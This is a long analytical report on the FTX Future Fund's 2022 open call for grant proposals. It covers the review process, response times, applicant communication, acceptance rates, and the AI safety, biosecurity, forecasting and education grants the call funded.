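The weight of the first score is also relevant to MatthiasSa's worry that hurried reviewers would rely on applicants' eminence. MatthiasSa accepted that this might be partly rational. A 100-word description and a few brief answers give a reviewer little evidence of whether the applicant can do the work, and a strong record is some of the best evidence available.

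He was concerned about the combined effect of many such judgements. A rich institution gains less from another grant than a poor one. People who think the contest is unfair may not enter the next one. A fund that keeps to familiar names loses the chance to reach new communities, which have their own talent and might later attract money from other donors.

Experts came in late and mostly read applications that had already impressed someone. They could catch a weak plan from a famous applicant, but they were much less likely to see a good plan from an unknown applicant whom the first reviewer had marked down. The second reader was the main protection for such plans. At most ten or so applications that scored below 6 were funded, which could mean that the first readers seldom made serious mistakes, or that nobody caught the ones they made.

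Beckstead and colleagues reported that most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in the fund's areas or from the effective altruism community. Reviewers may have favoured familiar people, or those people may have written more relevant proposals. A breakdown of scores by institution or career stage would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Beckstead and colleagues gave none.

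### The 14-day target

The fund said on its website that it aimed "to arrive at decisions on most proposals within 14 days", though more complex cases might take longer. The team would probably approve a request for less than $1 million within a week if they understood it, liked it and saw no major downside. They would quickly reject proposals that were a poor fit. Larger grants, and grants that affected whole communities, would have their own process.

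The wording did not make clear when the 14 days began. Some applicants counted from the day they applied and others from the deadline, which was midnight Pacific time on 21 March. The comments under the fund's posts give a rough timeline. One applicant, nickk, applied six days early and got an answer 15 days after applying, which was 9 days after the deadline.

| Date in 2022 | Days after the deadline | What happened |
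|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 0 | The call closed |
| 30 March | 9 | An applicant first reported a refusal under the announcement |
| 5 April | 15 | Applicants pointed out that two weeks had passed and asked for news |
| 21 April | 31 | About 30 of some 1,700 applications remained |
| 10 May | 50 | About 99% of applicants had a decision |
| 4 July | 105 | One applicant was still asking for a result |

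In the June update, the team reported that it had decided a large majority of applications within roughly two weeks but had needed longer, sometimes considerably longer, for about 12%. These applications were more complex, asked for more money, arrived close to the deadline, or were in fields the team knew less well. Twelve per cent of 1,700 is about 200. If that many were still open in early April, the fund had decided all but 30 of them by 21 April and about half of those 30 by 10 May.

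The complaints are consistent with this account but cannot confirm it. The fund received more than 1,700 applications, and a few dozen people wrote to ask where their answer was. Those who had already heard had little reason to comment. If the fund's own count of 12% is correct, it met its stated aim of deciding "most" proposals in 14 days.

But the target mainly measured how quickly the fund rejected applications. If 88% of applications got a decision in about two weeks, the fund made roughly 1,500 decisions in that time. It made only 69 grants in all, so at least 95% of those decisions were rejections. Stronger applicants probably waited longer, because they had to get past the experts, the discussion of possible harms and the sign-off. The June update gave no figure for how many approvals came within a week.

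IrenaK, a forum user, thought the fund should never have set such a tight target. She argued that a complex system of review was "almost impossible to achieve at that timeline", and that the late decisions suggested the fund had misjudged either its own capacity or the difficulty of the work. The delay might have forced applicants to change their plans. Beckstead conceded that the fund perhaps should have communicated more carefully, but he thought the website's text matched what had happened pretty closely.

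Two readings of each of the 1,700 applications come to 3,400 readings. If the four people on staff at the launch had done them all, each would have had 850, which takes about 140 hours at ten minutes per reading. They could have done this in the five weeks between the launch and 4 April, but only if they did little else and the applications did not all arrive at the end. They could not have put all 1,700 through the full procedure, with outside experts and a discussion of risks, in that time. The fund could meet its target because someone picked out a small share of the applications after a brief reading, and only those went through the full procedure.

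Other readers defended the speed. Peter Elam, whom the fund had turned down, called the basic design "awesome" for its low red tape and quick decisions, and hoped other large funders would copy it. He compared it to Fast Grants, which funded Covid-19 research in 2020 and made decisions in days. Ian David Moss also wanted the fund to keep moving fast, but he saw a weakness in the comparison. Fast Grants could be loose about process because it was a tiny supplement to an established system, the US National Institutes of Health, which spent more than $40 billion a year. The FTX Foundation was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism, so its procedures would be the established system for many applicants. Moss wanted it to be as ambitious about those procedures as about the projects.

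### Lost emails and silence

According to the form, applicants would receive a copy of their answers by email. Many of those who were anxious in late March simply could not find it. Alex Kaplan found the email in a spam folder and told several others in the thread to look there, and at least one of them found it. Steen Hoyer's copy arrived a day late. WilliamS received nothing, resubmitted the entire application, and again received nothing.

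Some of the fund's replies also failed to arrive or were unclear. When Kristin Van Wey wrote on 12 April that she had heard nothing, Ketan Ramakrishnan told her that the fund's email had bounced and he had resent it. Another applicant, karger, submitted two proposals and received a single rejection that did not identify which proposal it was for.

Applicants whose cases took longer were supposed to get an update, and according to the June report, "nearly everyone" did. A user called Writer got one promising further news within two weeks, or by about 20 April. When none came, Writer sent an email in early May, got no reply, and posted a comment on 10 May. Ramakrishnan responded by resolving the matter within a day. Another user, Khorton, knew two people who had similar experiences.

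Silence was hard to interpret for people in this position. The fund also had forms for expressing interest and for recommending a grant or a prize, and it replied to those only if it wanted to take the idea further. Someone who had used the main form might wonder whether the same rule applied. One applicant asked in early May whether six weeks of silence meant a refusal.

The fund had no contact form and directed questions to the comments under its announcement. This let applicants help one another, as Kaplan did, and made the fund's mistakes public. But anyone with a private problem had to describe it in public first, and Ramakrishnan then asked each of them to send him a direct message.

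### What a 4% acceptance rate shows

The fund accepted 4% of the applications. That spring, William MacAskill wrote in a forum post that it had rejected over 95%, and people soon cited the figure in a wider argument about whether effective altruists had become careless with money. The user mtrazzi found it useful because people had been guessing the rejection rate, and their guesses had contributed to the stories about free spending.

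Linch was surprised that anyone found the acceptance rate helpful. The rate depends on who applies, and a funder can lower it without becoming stricter if it advertises to people whose projects don't suit the fund. He gave the example of a Walmart in Washington, DC, that had reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in 2014, a higher rejection rate than the Future Fund's.

The fund's own figures support him. The acceptance rate was 4% overall but 18% among the applications with the best first scores. Another 1,700 hopeless applications would have lowered the overall rate to 2% without changing which grants the fund made. The team announced the call widely to reach strangers, so it was predictable that many applications would be unsuitable.

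The acceptance rate disproves the crudest version of the complaint, that the fund gave money to everyone who asked. It is weak evidence against the more serious version, that the fund's grants were too large or poorly chosen. It also doesn't cover the regrants and staff-led grants, which made up about four-fifths of the money the fund had committed by the end of June.

Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the acceptance rate was "much higher" for their top priorities, but they did not give the rate for proposals clearly within the fund's areas of interest. That number would have been the most useful one for someone deciding whether to apply.

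## AI safety applicants: who was funded and who was turned away

Artificial intelligence was one of the fund's strongest interests, and it received 15 of the 69 open-call grants, totaling about $5 million. Beckstead and colleagues give the open call's budget as $26 million in one part of the June update and $27 million in another. AI received 22% of the grants and, using the higher figure, 19% of the money.

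The average AI grant was about $333,000. The largest one the team described was $1.5 million to Cornell University, roughly 30% of the AI money, so the other 14 averaged about $250,000. Because the fund rounded its totals to the nearest million, the average for those 14 could be between about $214,000 and $286,000.

Biorisk received almost the same number of grants, 16, but they totaled $12 million, an average of $750,000 each. The gap may reflect different costs rather than a lower opinion of the AI applicants, since researchers who mainly need salaries and computers can ask for less than people who run a laboratory or develop equipment. The fund did not publish how much applicants in either area requested.

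The fund also did not publish how many of the 1,700 applications were about AI. If AI applicants had succeeded at the overall rate of 4%, there would have been about 375 of them. If they had succeeded at 18%, the rate for applicants with the best first scores, there would have been about 83. The fund accepted proposals within its priorities much more often than others, which suggests a number below 375. But applicants could choose the AI heading for projects that had little to do with safety, and many such applications would raise the number. On these assumptions, the fund turned away roughly 70 to 360 people or groups who had applied under AI.

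### Lionel Levine's grant

The Cornell grant was to support Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor, and his students and collaborators in work on alignment theory. Levine was known for research outside AI safety, in probability and combinatorics. He had studied the abelian sandpile, a model in which grains collect on a grid and topple onto neighbouring squares.

Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers change how a model is trained and measure how its behaviour differs. Theorists look for results that don't depend on any one model. They might ask when a system that behaved well in training will keep doing so in new situations, or how people could check the work of a system more capable than they are. A mathematician can try to state such a question precisely enough to prove something about it, but a theorem only covers systems that satisfy its assumptions, and a large neural network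 may not. The fund's one-sentence description of Levine's grant named no research questions, so readers could not judge how he meant to deal with this problem.

In June, the Future Fund team considered whether the open call had introduced it to projects it might not otherwise have funded. It thought the results were as good as expected in biosecurity and worse in other areas. The only example it gave for AI alignment was Levine's application.

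The team did not explain this choice. The most likely reason is that Levine was an established academic from another field who offered to work on alignment, while most of the applicants who interested the team already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. But the newcomers the team had most hoped for were technology founders, and a professor with a group of students was not a massively scalable project, however good the research.

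The fund capped university overheads at 10%. If the $1.5 million grant included overheads at that rate, Cornell would have kept about $136,000, leaving $1.36 million for the research. At a 40% rate, Cornell would have kept about $429,000. The cap would therefore have left Levine's group almost $300,000 more for research, which exceeds the average size of the other AI grants.

It is less clear whether Cornell received all of the money. Beckstead and colleagues listed their grants but not how much of each they had paid. FTX collapsed a little over four months later, and the departing staff expected many commitments to go unmet. A university due to receive its grant in yearly instalments could have lost most of it.

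Grantees who had already been paid could still lose the money, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can sometimes recover gifts it made before the bankruptcy and use them to repay creditors. Open Philanthropy, whose legal team followed the FTX case, pointed charities to a 2024 report by a court-appointed examiner. FTX's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, had given the examiner a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had concentrated first on recovering the large ones. Levine's grant was one of only 41 among the Future Fund's first 262 that were worth $500,000 or more, so the lawyers had more reason to look at it than at a student's stipend.

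### The other fourteen

Levine's was the only AI grant from the open call that the team described in its June update. The other projects it praised there were mostly about other subjects. It named six people or groups that had sent it new, interesting and large proposals, including Ray Amjad, who wanted to find talented students, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt. The others worked mainly on forecasting or prediction markets, and none was an AI safety group.

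The team also said its ideas list had strongly influenced two projects, a survey of academic experts and a set of forecasts for Our World in Data charts. It mentioned "a couple of other cases" without identifying them, which may have included an AI project. But there is no named example of someone reading an AI entry on the list and starting an AI safety organisation with an open-call grant.

This is weak evidence that the AI proposals were disappointing. AI safety was one of the main concerns of effective altruists, and Open Philanthropy had funded it for years. A sound proposal from a known AI safety researcher could have been well worth $250,000 without surprising anyone at the fund. The June update was about what the fund had learned from its experiments, and the fund would have learned very little from a grant like that.

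### Sixty grants from regrantors

The outside regrantors made four times as many AI grants as the open call and spent about twice as much on them.

| Route | AI grants | Money for AI | Average AI grant | AI share of the route's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 15 | $5 million | $333,000 | 19% |
| Regrantors | 60 | $11 million | $183,000 | 35% |
| Staff-led | 1 | $5 million | $5 million | 7% |

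The fund reported a total of $20 million for AI, but the figures in the table add up to $21 million because of rounding. The team did not identify the single staff-led grant.

Much of the regrantors' apparent enthusiasm for AI comes from one $5 million grant to Ought, a research organisation, for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The fund almost certainly counted this grant under AI, because it was larger than the regrantors' entire total for epistemic institutions, the other obvious category. Without the Ought grant, AI's share of the regrantors' money drops from 35% to about 23%, not far above its share of the open call. The other 59 AI grants average about $100,000.

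Many grants were much smaller. Regrantors made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, most of it in AI safety. These may have made up as much as a third of the 60 AI grants, but probably no more than a twentieth of the money. Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing costs while doing alignment research, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for research on AI safety.

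The ML Safety Scholars Program was a larger attempt to bring in students. A regrantor recommended up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning, deep learning and technical topics in safety. The course had room for up to 100 students and would cost about $4,900 per student if it filled every place and spent the full amount. That was about as much as one of the smaller summer grants, but students could take part without knowing a regrantor because only the people running the course needed to know one.

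Other regrants funded competitions. A $50,000 grant paid for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Entrants had to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under certain unknown conditions. Safety researchers care about this because a system could pass all its developers' tests and still behave badly in a situation they had not tried. Another $30,000 went to three prizes for papers on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it. The organisers planned to favour papers more relevant to long-term dangers than most work on the subject.

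Like the open call, the competitions were meant to reach capable people outside the fund's usual circles. But a machine-learning researcher could enter a competition without starting an organisation or caring very much about humanity's long-term prospects. The weakness of a prize is that it may pay for a single paper without affecting what the winner does next.

Regrantors also supported work on policy and expert opinion. The Federation of American Scientists was to receive $1 million to employ a researcher and an assistant for three years to work on high-skilled immigration and AI policy. AI Impacts, a research group, was to receive up to $250,000 to repeat its survey of machine-learning researchers, which the fund's ideas list had cited as a model for expert polling. The fund did not say whether it counted these two grants under AI.

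### Who could use each route

The open call's $100,000 minimum excluded most people who wanted funding for a few months to learn about AI safety. Peng's and Kwa's grants were each less than half the minimum. The fund occasionally made exceptions, but someone who needed $40,000 and read the rule would probably not have applied.

Across all subjects, 110 of the regrantors' 168 grants were for less than $50,000. A regrantor could act on a conversation, or on work that was never meant as an application. In the clearest example from the June update, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, so Leach could accept it before he had to answer a law firm's job offer. The same speed would have helped a student choosing between a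 summer of AI safety research and an internship.

The drawback was that a student had to be noticed by a regrantor who was making grants. More than half of the regrantors had made none by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The open call was the better chance for someone with no such contact, provided the project was large enough. It also suited an established academic like Levine, who could describe several years of work by a group and had a university to administer the money.

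It is hard to tell whether the fund's own staff would have approved the small AI grants. Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured by money, without giving the regrantor's judgement special weight. But the 110 grants below $50,000 came to only about $2 million of the regrantors' $31 million, so the staff could have doubted every one of them and still reached 80%. The regrantors' judgement may have made the most difference in the small career grants, which barely affect a percentage measured by money.

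Manifold Markets applied through the open call, but the update lists the $1 million investment in it among the regrants. An AI safety group missing from the open call's 15 grants may likewise have been funded through a regrant.

### Reasons for refusing

The fund had promised to keep applications private, and it published no list of the people it turned down. It did publish some general complaints about the 1,700 applications. These are the best guide to why an AI safety proposal might have failed, although they were not about AI in particular.

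Vagueness was one of the team's most common complaints. The team preferred to see a first draft or a prototype, which is fair to someone who wants to build a dataset or a tool for examining models, but harder on a theorist, who often can't know what the result will look like until the work is well under way. A theorist's nearest equivalent to a prototype might be a careful definition or a proof for a very simple case.

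Levine's grant shows that the fund did not rule out theory. His application may have been much more specific than the fund's one-sentence summary of it. His record as a mathematician may also have reassured reviewers about whatever the plan left open. If so, they would have been more likely to find an equally open-ended plan vague when it came from a graduate student. MatthiasSa had worried about this before the deadline, but testing it would require the applications and their scores.

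The team also wanted people in effective altruism to propose less "meta" work, meaning work on the movement and its members, and more work on the problems themselves. In AI safety, a retreat for people considering the field would be meta, while a new method for detecting deception by a model would be direct work. Many useful projects fall in between, such as courses like ML Safety Scholars, which do no research themselves but may train future researchers.

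The fund's spending suggests that this was a preference, not a rule. It made ten open-call grants, worth about $3 million, under the effective altruism heading. Across all its funding routes, it had given $34 million to effective altruism by the end of June, more than to any other area, compared with $20 million to AI. Applicants who proposed to recruit or train AI safety researchers were offering a kind of work that the fund often paid for.

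The team thought many applicants had stretched an existing project to fit an area of interest, and AI must also have been a tempting choice for them. A software company can describe almost any product as a way of making AI more useful or trustworthy. But it is not always obvious whether a project is relevant or stretched. Elicit, for example, was a product that helped people do research. The argument for counting it as alignment work was that it used a "process-based" system, in which people supervise the steps an AI takes to reach an answer instead of judging only the final result. If a system becomes too capable for anyone to check its conclusions directly, people may still be able to check the steps.

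A sceptic could reply that Elicit's users mainly wanted a good research assistant, and that better assistants might speed up AI development as much as safety. This objection is strongest if the method of supervision works only for literature searches and similar tasks, and weaker if it would also let people oversee much more capable systems. The regrantor and the fund evidently found the case good enough for $5 million. A hurried reviewer might have thought a less well-known company with a similar argument was exaggerating its product's relevance to safety.

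Finally, some applicants asked for too much at once, with requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The team appreciated the ambition but wanted projects to start no larger than necessary and expand after they had shown signs of working. Applicants could easily have missed this preference, since the form had a question about how much they could spend at maximum scale. An AI safety group that planned to start with 50 researchers would have done better to ask for money to hire the first three.

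These complaints explain why the fund rejected weak applications better than they explain why it rejected roughly 280 with a high first score. It is unlikely that most of those were clearly vague or off topic, and the team did not publish how it decided the borderline cases.

### What a refusal meant

Some refused applicants identified themselves in public, but the best-known accounts offer little evidence about AI safety applicants. nickk's product was for organisations that wanted to improve their social impact, and Peter Elam's comment was about the speed of the process. The fund gave most applicants no reasons, so even an AI safety researcher who wrote about a refusal could usually only guess at the cause. People who write about a rejection may also be unusually angry, or unusually confident that their work was good.

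Only one of the 15 successful AI proposals has been described publicly, and the refused ones are private. The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether the fund preferred theorists to experimenters or professors to independent researchers, or whether it turned down better AI safety work than it funded.

Applicants the Future Fund turned down could still seek money elsewhere. A commenter on the June update encouraged people who might become good at technical AI safety research to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate, older grantmaker within EA Funds. The commenter thought it was better equipped to judge such applications than many individual regrantors, partly because it had a network of advisers. The Future Fund was considering asking future applicants what funding they already had and where else they had applied. Without that information, its reviewers had to guess whether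 an AI safety researcher they turned down would stop working on the problem or do the same work with another funder's money.

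## Biosecurity, forecasting and education projects the call funded

The open call also funded 54 projects outside AI, for about $22 million. More than half of that money went to biorisk.

| Area of interest | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 16 | $12 million |
| Effective altruism | 10 | $3 million |
| Epistemic institutions | 9 | $3 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 5 | $2 million |
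| Great power relations | 3 | $1 million |
| Economic growth, space governance, values and research | 7 | under $1 million each |
| Other | 4 | $1 million |

In its June update, the Future Fund named the recipients of 11 of these grants and gave the size of five, which totaled $2.9 million. The team chose examples it found interesting or representative, so they are probably somewhat better than the average of the 54.

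As with Levine's grant, these amounts are commitments, and the fund may not have paid them all. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that FTX's collapse had left some researchers at top universities without promised money, and that others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in either position if they worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the longtermist part of the EA community. A biosecurity laboratory clearly qualified, but a group that polled academics or forecast charts had a weaker claim, so a missed payment could have hurt it more.

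### Why biorisk did well in the open call

Biorisk was the only one of the fund's larger areas that received more money through the open call than from regrantors, who made 11 biorisk grants worth about $1 million. The fund's own staff committed $18 million in three grants, including a $10 million investment in HelixNano for early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against every variant.

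Budget size is one likely reason for the difference. Many regrantors had budgets near $100,000, enough to support one person for a year but not to equip a laboratory. The average biorisk grant was $750,000 from the open call and roughly $90,000 from the regrantors. Another possible reason is that few regrantors knew much about biosecurity, but the fund kept their names private, so outsiders could not check.

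### SecureBio

SecureBio, a non-profit co-founded by Kevin Esvelt, was to receive $1.2 million to hire several key staff. The fund said SecureBio was working on universal screening of DNA synthesis, a reliable early warning system, and better protective equipment for essential workers. Each would be a backup for the one before it. Screening makes dangerous pathogens harder to obtain, early warning detects one that is already spreading, and protective equipment keeps hospitals and power stations running while others respond.

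Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Screening is necessary because someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus could order its genes instead of finding a sample. Before shipping an order, a company that screens compares it with known dangerous sequences and may also check who the customer is.

SecureBio's goal of universal screening is hard to achieve. If nine companies in ten screen their orders, an attacker can go to the tenth. The nine also have a reason to stop, because screening is a cost that their competitor avoids. Governments can solve this by making screening compulsory, but the United States was still debating the matter four years after the grant. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, counted the first serious bipartisan legislation to require screening among the more consequential developments of that spring.

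SecureBio has made much more visible progress on early warning. Its system closely resembles the "early detection center" on the fund's list, although the fund did not attribute the project to the list. SecureBio works with a partner network called CASPER, which sequences the genetic material in city wastewater. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* explains how the organisation uses the data. The laboratory methods concentrate on viruses but do not target particular ones, and the sequencing machines typically produce about a billion pairs of reads (short stretches of genetic sequence) from each sample.

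Software then raises an automatic alert if any reads match a known pathogen of concern. It also looks for engineered pathogens by searching for chimeras, which are reads that join sequences not normally found together in nature. A single short read contains little information about the organism it came from, so a second program reconstructs the sequence on either side of it, and analysts judge whether the result looks dangerous.

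This method once found a genetically engineered cytomegalovirus, a common virus that is usually harmless to healthy people. The virus came from vaccine development at one of the sites the network covered. The detection is good evidence that the method can find an engineered virus in sewage even when no one knows in advance which virus to look for. It also means that legitimate research will set off alerts, and someone has to investigate each one. One detection doesn't show how many other engineered viruses the system missed.

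In March 2026, SecureBio reported that the network had made 1.3 trillion reads public. This was most of the metagenomic wastewater data in SRA, the main public archive for sequencing data. SecureBio had also greatly expanded its collection of nasal swabs and was moving to a larger laboratory.

In August 2026, SecureBio still took fourteen days to get a usable result after taking a sample. That month it announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time to three days. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow almost thirteenfold in the eleven days saved. SecureBio expected most of the improvement to come from routine operations: moving samples faster, automating their preparation, and reorganising the data processing to use more computers at once.

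The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but ran well below that because sequencing supplies cost so much. With the grant, it aimed to sequence 80 billion read pairs a week, or about 80 samples at a billion read pairs each. It also planned to collect nasal swabs in three more cities, test whether the system consistently missed any class of virus, and pay outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. SecureBio said that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money and effort. In 2026, its detection system worked but was still too slow and too small for the job the Future Fund had described.

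### How much the 2022 grant mattered

SecureBio's growth is difficult to trace to the Future Fund. According to Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, a summary of its accounts, SecureBio had revenue of $4.3 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, nearly all from donations and none from government grants. It spent about $726,000 on salaries and benefits in 2023. At that rate, the fund's $1.2 million would have paid all its staff for more than a year and a half, so the commitment was large for such a young organisation.

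But SecureBio also had major support from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $1.4 million over three years for its research on the risks of advanced biotechnology, $570,000 for an early warning project led by Jeff Kaufman, and $3.4 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, the program that became SecureBio Detection. These grants total about $5.4 million, or four and a half times the Future Fund's commitment. SecureBio could probably have survived without the Future Fund's money, so its survival doesn't prove that the money arrived.

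The Future Fund may still have helped by letting SecureBio hire earlier. Staff who started in the summer of 2022 could have had a pilot ready to show the next donor a year later. Confirming this would require knowing when the fund paid, whom SecureBio hired with the money, and whether Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded the same hires.

SecureBio now also does work that the fund's grant description did not mention. Its AI division tests whether advanced models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. In its review of 2025, SecureBio reported that the division had given a national security briefing on what these models could do and had presented its work to US export-control officials.

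This creates a possible conflict of interest, because one SecureBio division evaluates OpenAI's models while the OpenAI Foundation funds another division's detection work. SecureBio said that the two divisions had separate leaders and budgets, and that the grant could fund only detection and did not limit what anyone at the organisation could publish. These arrangements guard against direct pressure, but they offer less protection against evaluators becoming slightly more generous to a company whose foundation supports their colleagues.

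### Masks, radiation and the weapons treaty

Beckstead and colleagues gave six examples of biosecurity projects that the fund might not have considered without the call, two each on protective equipment, killing or disabling pathogens, and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

Michael Robkin and Greg Liu of Virginia Tech received the grants for protective equipment. Longtermists care about masks and suits because an extremely bad pandemic could do more damage by emptying workplaces than by infection alone. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* explains that many people can avoid infection by staying at home, but those who produce food, treat patients or distribute electricity cannot. Ordinary N95 masks may not protect these workers well enough against a highly contagious disease, and if too many stayed away or fell ill, essential services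 could fail.

Unlike a vaccine, better equipment can work against a pathogen that nobody has identified. But someone must make it before the emergency and get it to the right people, which a research grant does not do. The fund's description of SecureBio's work included coordination and delivery for this reason. The June update did not describe Robkin's or Liu's designs, so it is unclear how close either was to being ready to manufacture.

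Justin Mares was to receive $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses. The term covers everything from radio waves to X-rays, and the fund did not specify which part he would investigate. Ultraviolet light, the familiar example, stops viruses from reproducing by damaging their genetic material, but the lamps that hospitals have long used can also injure skin and eyes. Researchers, including some at SecureBio, have therefore studied far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that penetrates living tissue much less.

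Any such method has to disable viruses in the air at a dose that people in the room can safely tolerate. When a funder does not know whether this is possible, it is sensible to fund a feasibility study, since a clear negative answer for $140,000 could save others from spending millions. Emilio Alarcon of the University of Ottawa received a grant for related work on sterilising pathogens, but the update did not give the amount.

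The two treaty grants went to MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Compliance is harder to check than it is for nuclear weapons, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, and a dangerous culture is small enough to hide or destroy in a day. The fund said only that the grants were for "strengthening the BWC", which could mean anything from better inspection methods to diplomacy.

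The Council on Strategic Risks is still active in the field and contributed to the July 2026 issue of GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks. The same issue announced that another group, Blueprint Biosecurity, had opened its first request for proposals on detecting biological threats without a list of known pathogens. That is also an open call, but it covers only one technical problem, so it is likely to attract far fewer unsuitable applicants.

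### Two projects from the list

Apollo Academic Surveys was to receive $250,000 to launch a service that would collect the views of academic experts in many fields and publish them online for free. It was one of two named projects that the fund traced to its ideas list, where the idea was called "expert polling for everything".

Apollo still aimed to cover many fields, but its budget was modest. Regrantors had offered AI Impacts up to the same amount, $250,000, for one survey of one profession. If Apollo covered ten fields, it would have had $25,000 for each. It would have had to use short questionnaires and pay experts little or nothing, and busy people often ignore such requests. If only those with strong opinions reply, the results are not a good guide to what the field believes.

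The fund had also suggested that customers might eventually pay for the answers, but publishing them for free makes that harder. A government or company might still pay to put its own question to the panel. However, the most useful polls may be on disputes that matter to the public but to no particular customer, and those would still need a donor.

The other project was a set of forecasts by Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, for charts in Our World in Data. The fund's entry was already close to a specification, with 500 forecasts covering a hundred charts at five time horizons each. Good Judgment already had the forecasters, so it could take on the work without starting a new organization.

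The fund backed two other groups to do similar work, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting and Metaculus. A regrantor recommended $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, where a director and a team of experts would forecast trends from Our World in Data, among other subjects, and explain their reasoning. Metaculus lets anyone submit predictions.

Funding three teams to study the same collection of charts could have been a useful experiment. If they had all forecast the same charts on the same dates, their later scores would have helped show whether a few proven forecasters did better than a large open group, and whether having to explain an estimate improved it. The June update mentioned no plan to coordinate them this way.

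Anyone with a record of the one-year and three-year forecasts made in 2022 can now score them, but the ten-year forecasts cannot be scored until 2032 and the hundred-year ones until 2122. As a longtermist fund, the Future Fund cared most about the distant future, and accuracy over three years is only weak evidence that someone can predict a century ahead. The explanations behind the forecasts may be more useful than the numbers, because a reader can already judge an argument about energy prices or birth rates.

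Apollo and Good Judgment had only just begun when the fund credited the list with shaping them. Beckstead and colleagues published the update about three months after most applicants heard back, and they neither reported results from either project nor explained how they judged the list's influence. The list may have given Apollo's founders the whole idea, or it may have persuaded people with a similar plan that this was a good time to ask for money. In the second case, the list still helped, but the project might have gone ahead with another funder.

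### Which route paid Manifold Markets

Manifold Markets appears twice in the update, among the notable open-call applicants and among the largest regrants. It probably applied through the open call, and the fund then paid it through the regranting program. The totals are consistent with this. Regrants under epistemic institutions came to about $4 million, and four of the regrants the fund described seem to belong in that category: $2 million for the Swift Centre, $1 million for Manifold, $500,000 for a project to label misinformation in news articles, and $200,000 for a programming language for estimates. Together they make $3.7 million. The fund did not explain why it used this route, though a regrantor may have acted before the open call's reviewers had finished.

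The investment in Manifold is therefore not one of the open call's 69 grants, though the call may have helped the fund find Manifold. The investment was for a play-money platform, where traders win and lose points instead of cash. Manifold was also experimenting with the charity markets described in its application and with impact certificates, which let people buy and sell the credit for a charitable project.

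Alongside Manifold, the fund named Sage, Global Guessing and Nathan Young as applicants with an interest in forecasting, but it did not give the size of any grant to these three. Further details on two of the proposals it praised were still pending at the end of June, so applicants on this list had not necessarily been paid.

### Finding and advising students

Ray Amjad was to receive $300,000 to create an organisation that would look for exceptional young students around the world and connect them with support to work on humanity's long-term problems. Non-trivial Pursuits was to receive $1 million for a new outreach project to help students learn about careers, develop their skills, and plan to work on the most pressing problems.

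Both projects assumed that a small change in a young person's plans can have a large effect over a forty-year career. Amjad's project had to find unusually able people, wherever they lived. A very talented student in a poor country may have no teacher who recognises that talent, so a good search could help someone whom universities and employers would have missed. Non-trivial could help students who were easier to find but had not thought about which problems to work on.

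The two projects would also need different evidence of success. A talent search can measure how well its students do in mathematics or science, but it also has to show that its support changed what they could do, because many would have done well anyway. A careers project can survey students about their plans before and after advising them, but teenagers often change their minds, and those who say they want to work on pandemics may never do so. A convincing test of either project would compare participants with similar students who did not take part and follow both groups for years, but the fund closed long before anyone could have finished such a test.

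The fund's staff had also committed $5 million to a similar project, the Atlas Fellowship, for scholarships and a summer program for talented high school students. Amjad and Non-trivial together were to receive about a quarter as much. Beckstead and colleagues called Atlas a clear example of the kind of massively scalable project they had hoped for, but it had not come from the open call.

### New ventures, familiar groups and the list

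The fund's descriptions of its non-AI grantees do not follow a single pattern.

| Recipient | Committed | New or existing | How the fund accounted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | Young organisation, hiring staff | No account given |
| Justin Mares | $140,000 | Feasibility study | Might not otherwise have considered it |
| Robkin, Liu, Alarcon, MITRE, Council on Strategic Risks | Not given | Mostly people at established institutions | Might not otherwise have considered them |
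| Apollo Academic Surveys | $250,000 | New organisation | Ideas list played a major role |
| Good Judgment Inc | Not given | Existing company | Ideas list played a major role |
| Ray Amjad | $300,000 | New organisation | Ambitious proposal from the EA community |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1 million | New project | No account given |

Apollo, Amjad and Non-trivial were using the money to start new projects, which was what the fund had most wanted from the call. Their three grants totalled $1.55 million, slightly more than the grant to Cornell for Levine. Most of the biosecurity applicants who were new to the fund already had the backing of a university or institute. They needed money for a particular piece of work, and the fund did not have to persuade them to found an organisation.

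The fund did not credit its list with any of the six biosecurity projects that it might have missed without the open call. For those projects, the invitation to apply seems to have mattered more than the suggested ideas. The list's clearest successes were in polling and forecasting, where an entry could describe the product in a paragraph and someone could start with a small team. A paragraph is less useful for a new mask or sterilisation method, which depends on technical knowledge that the applicant has and the funder lacks.

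Good Judgment is a weak example of what an open call can add, because the fund knew exactly which forecasts it wanted and could have paid a forecasting company to make them. Commissioning Alarcon's work would have been much harder, since the fund would first have had to know that a researcher in Ottawa had something to propose.

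## The dispute over rejecting applicants without feedback

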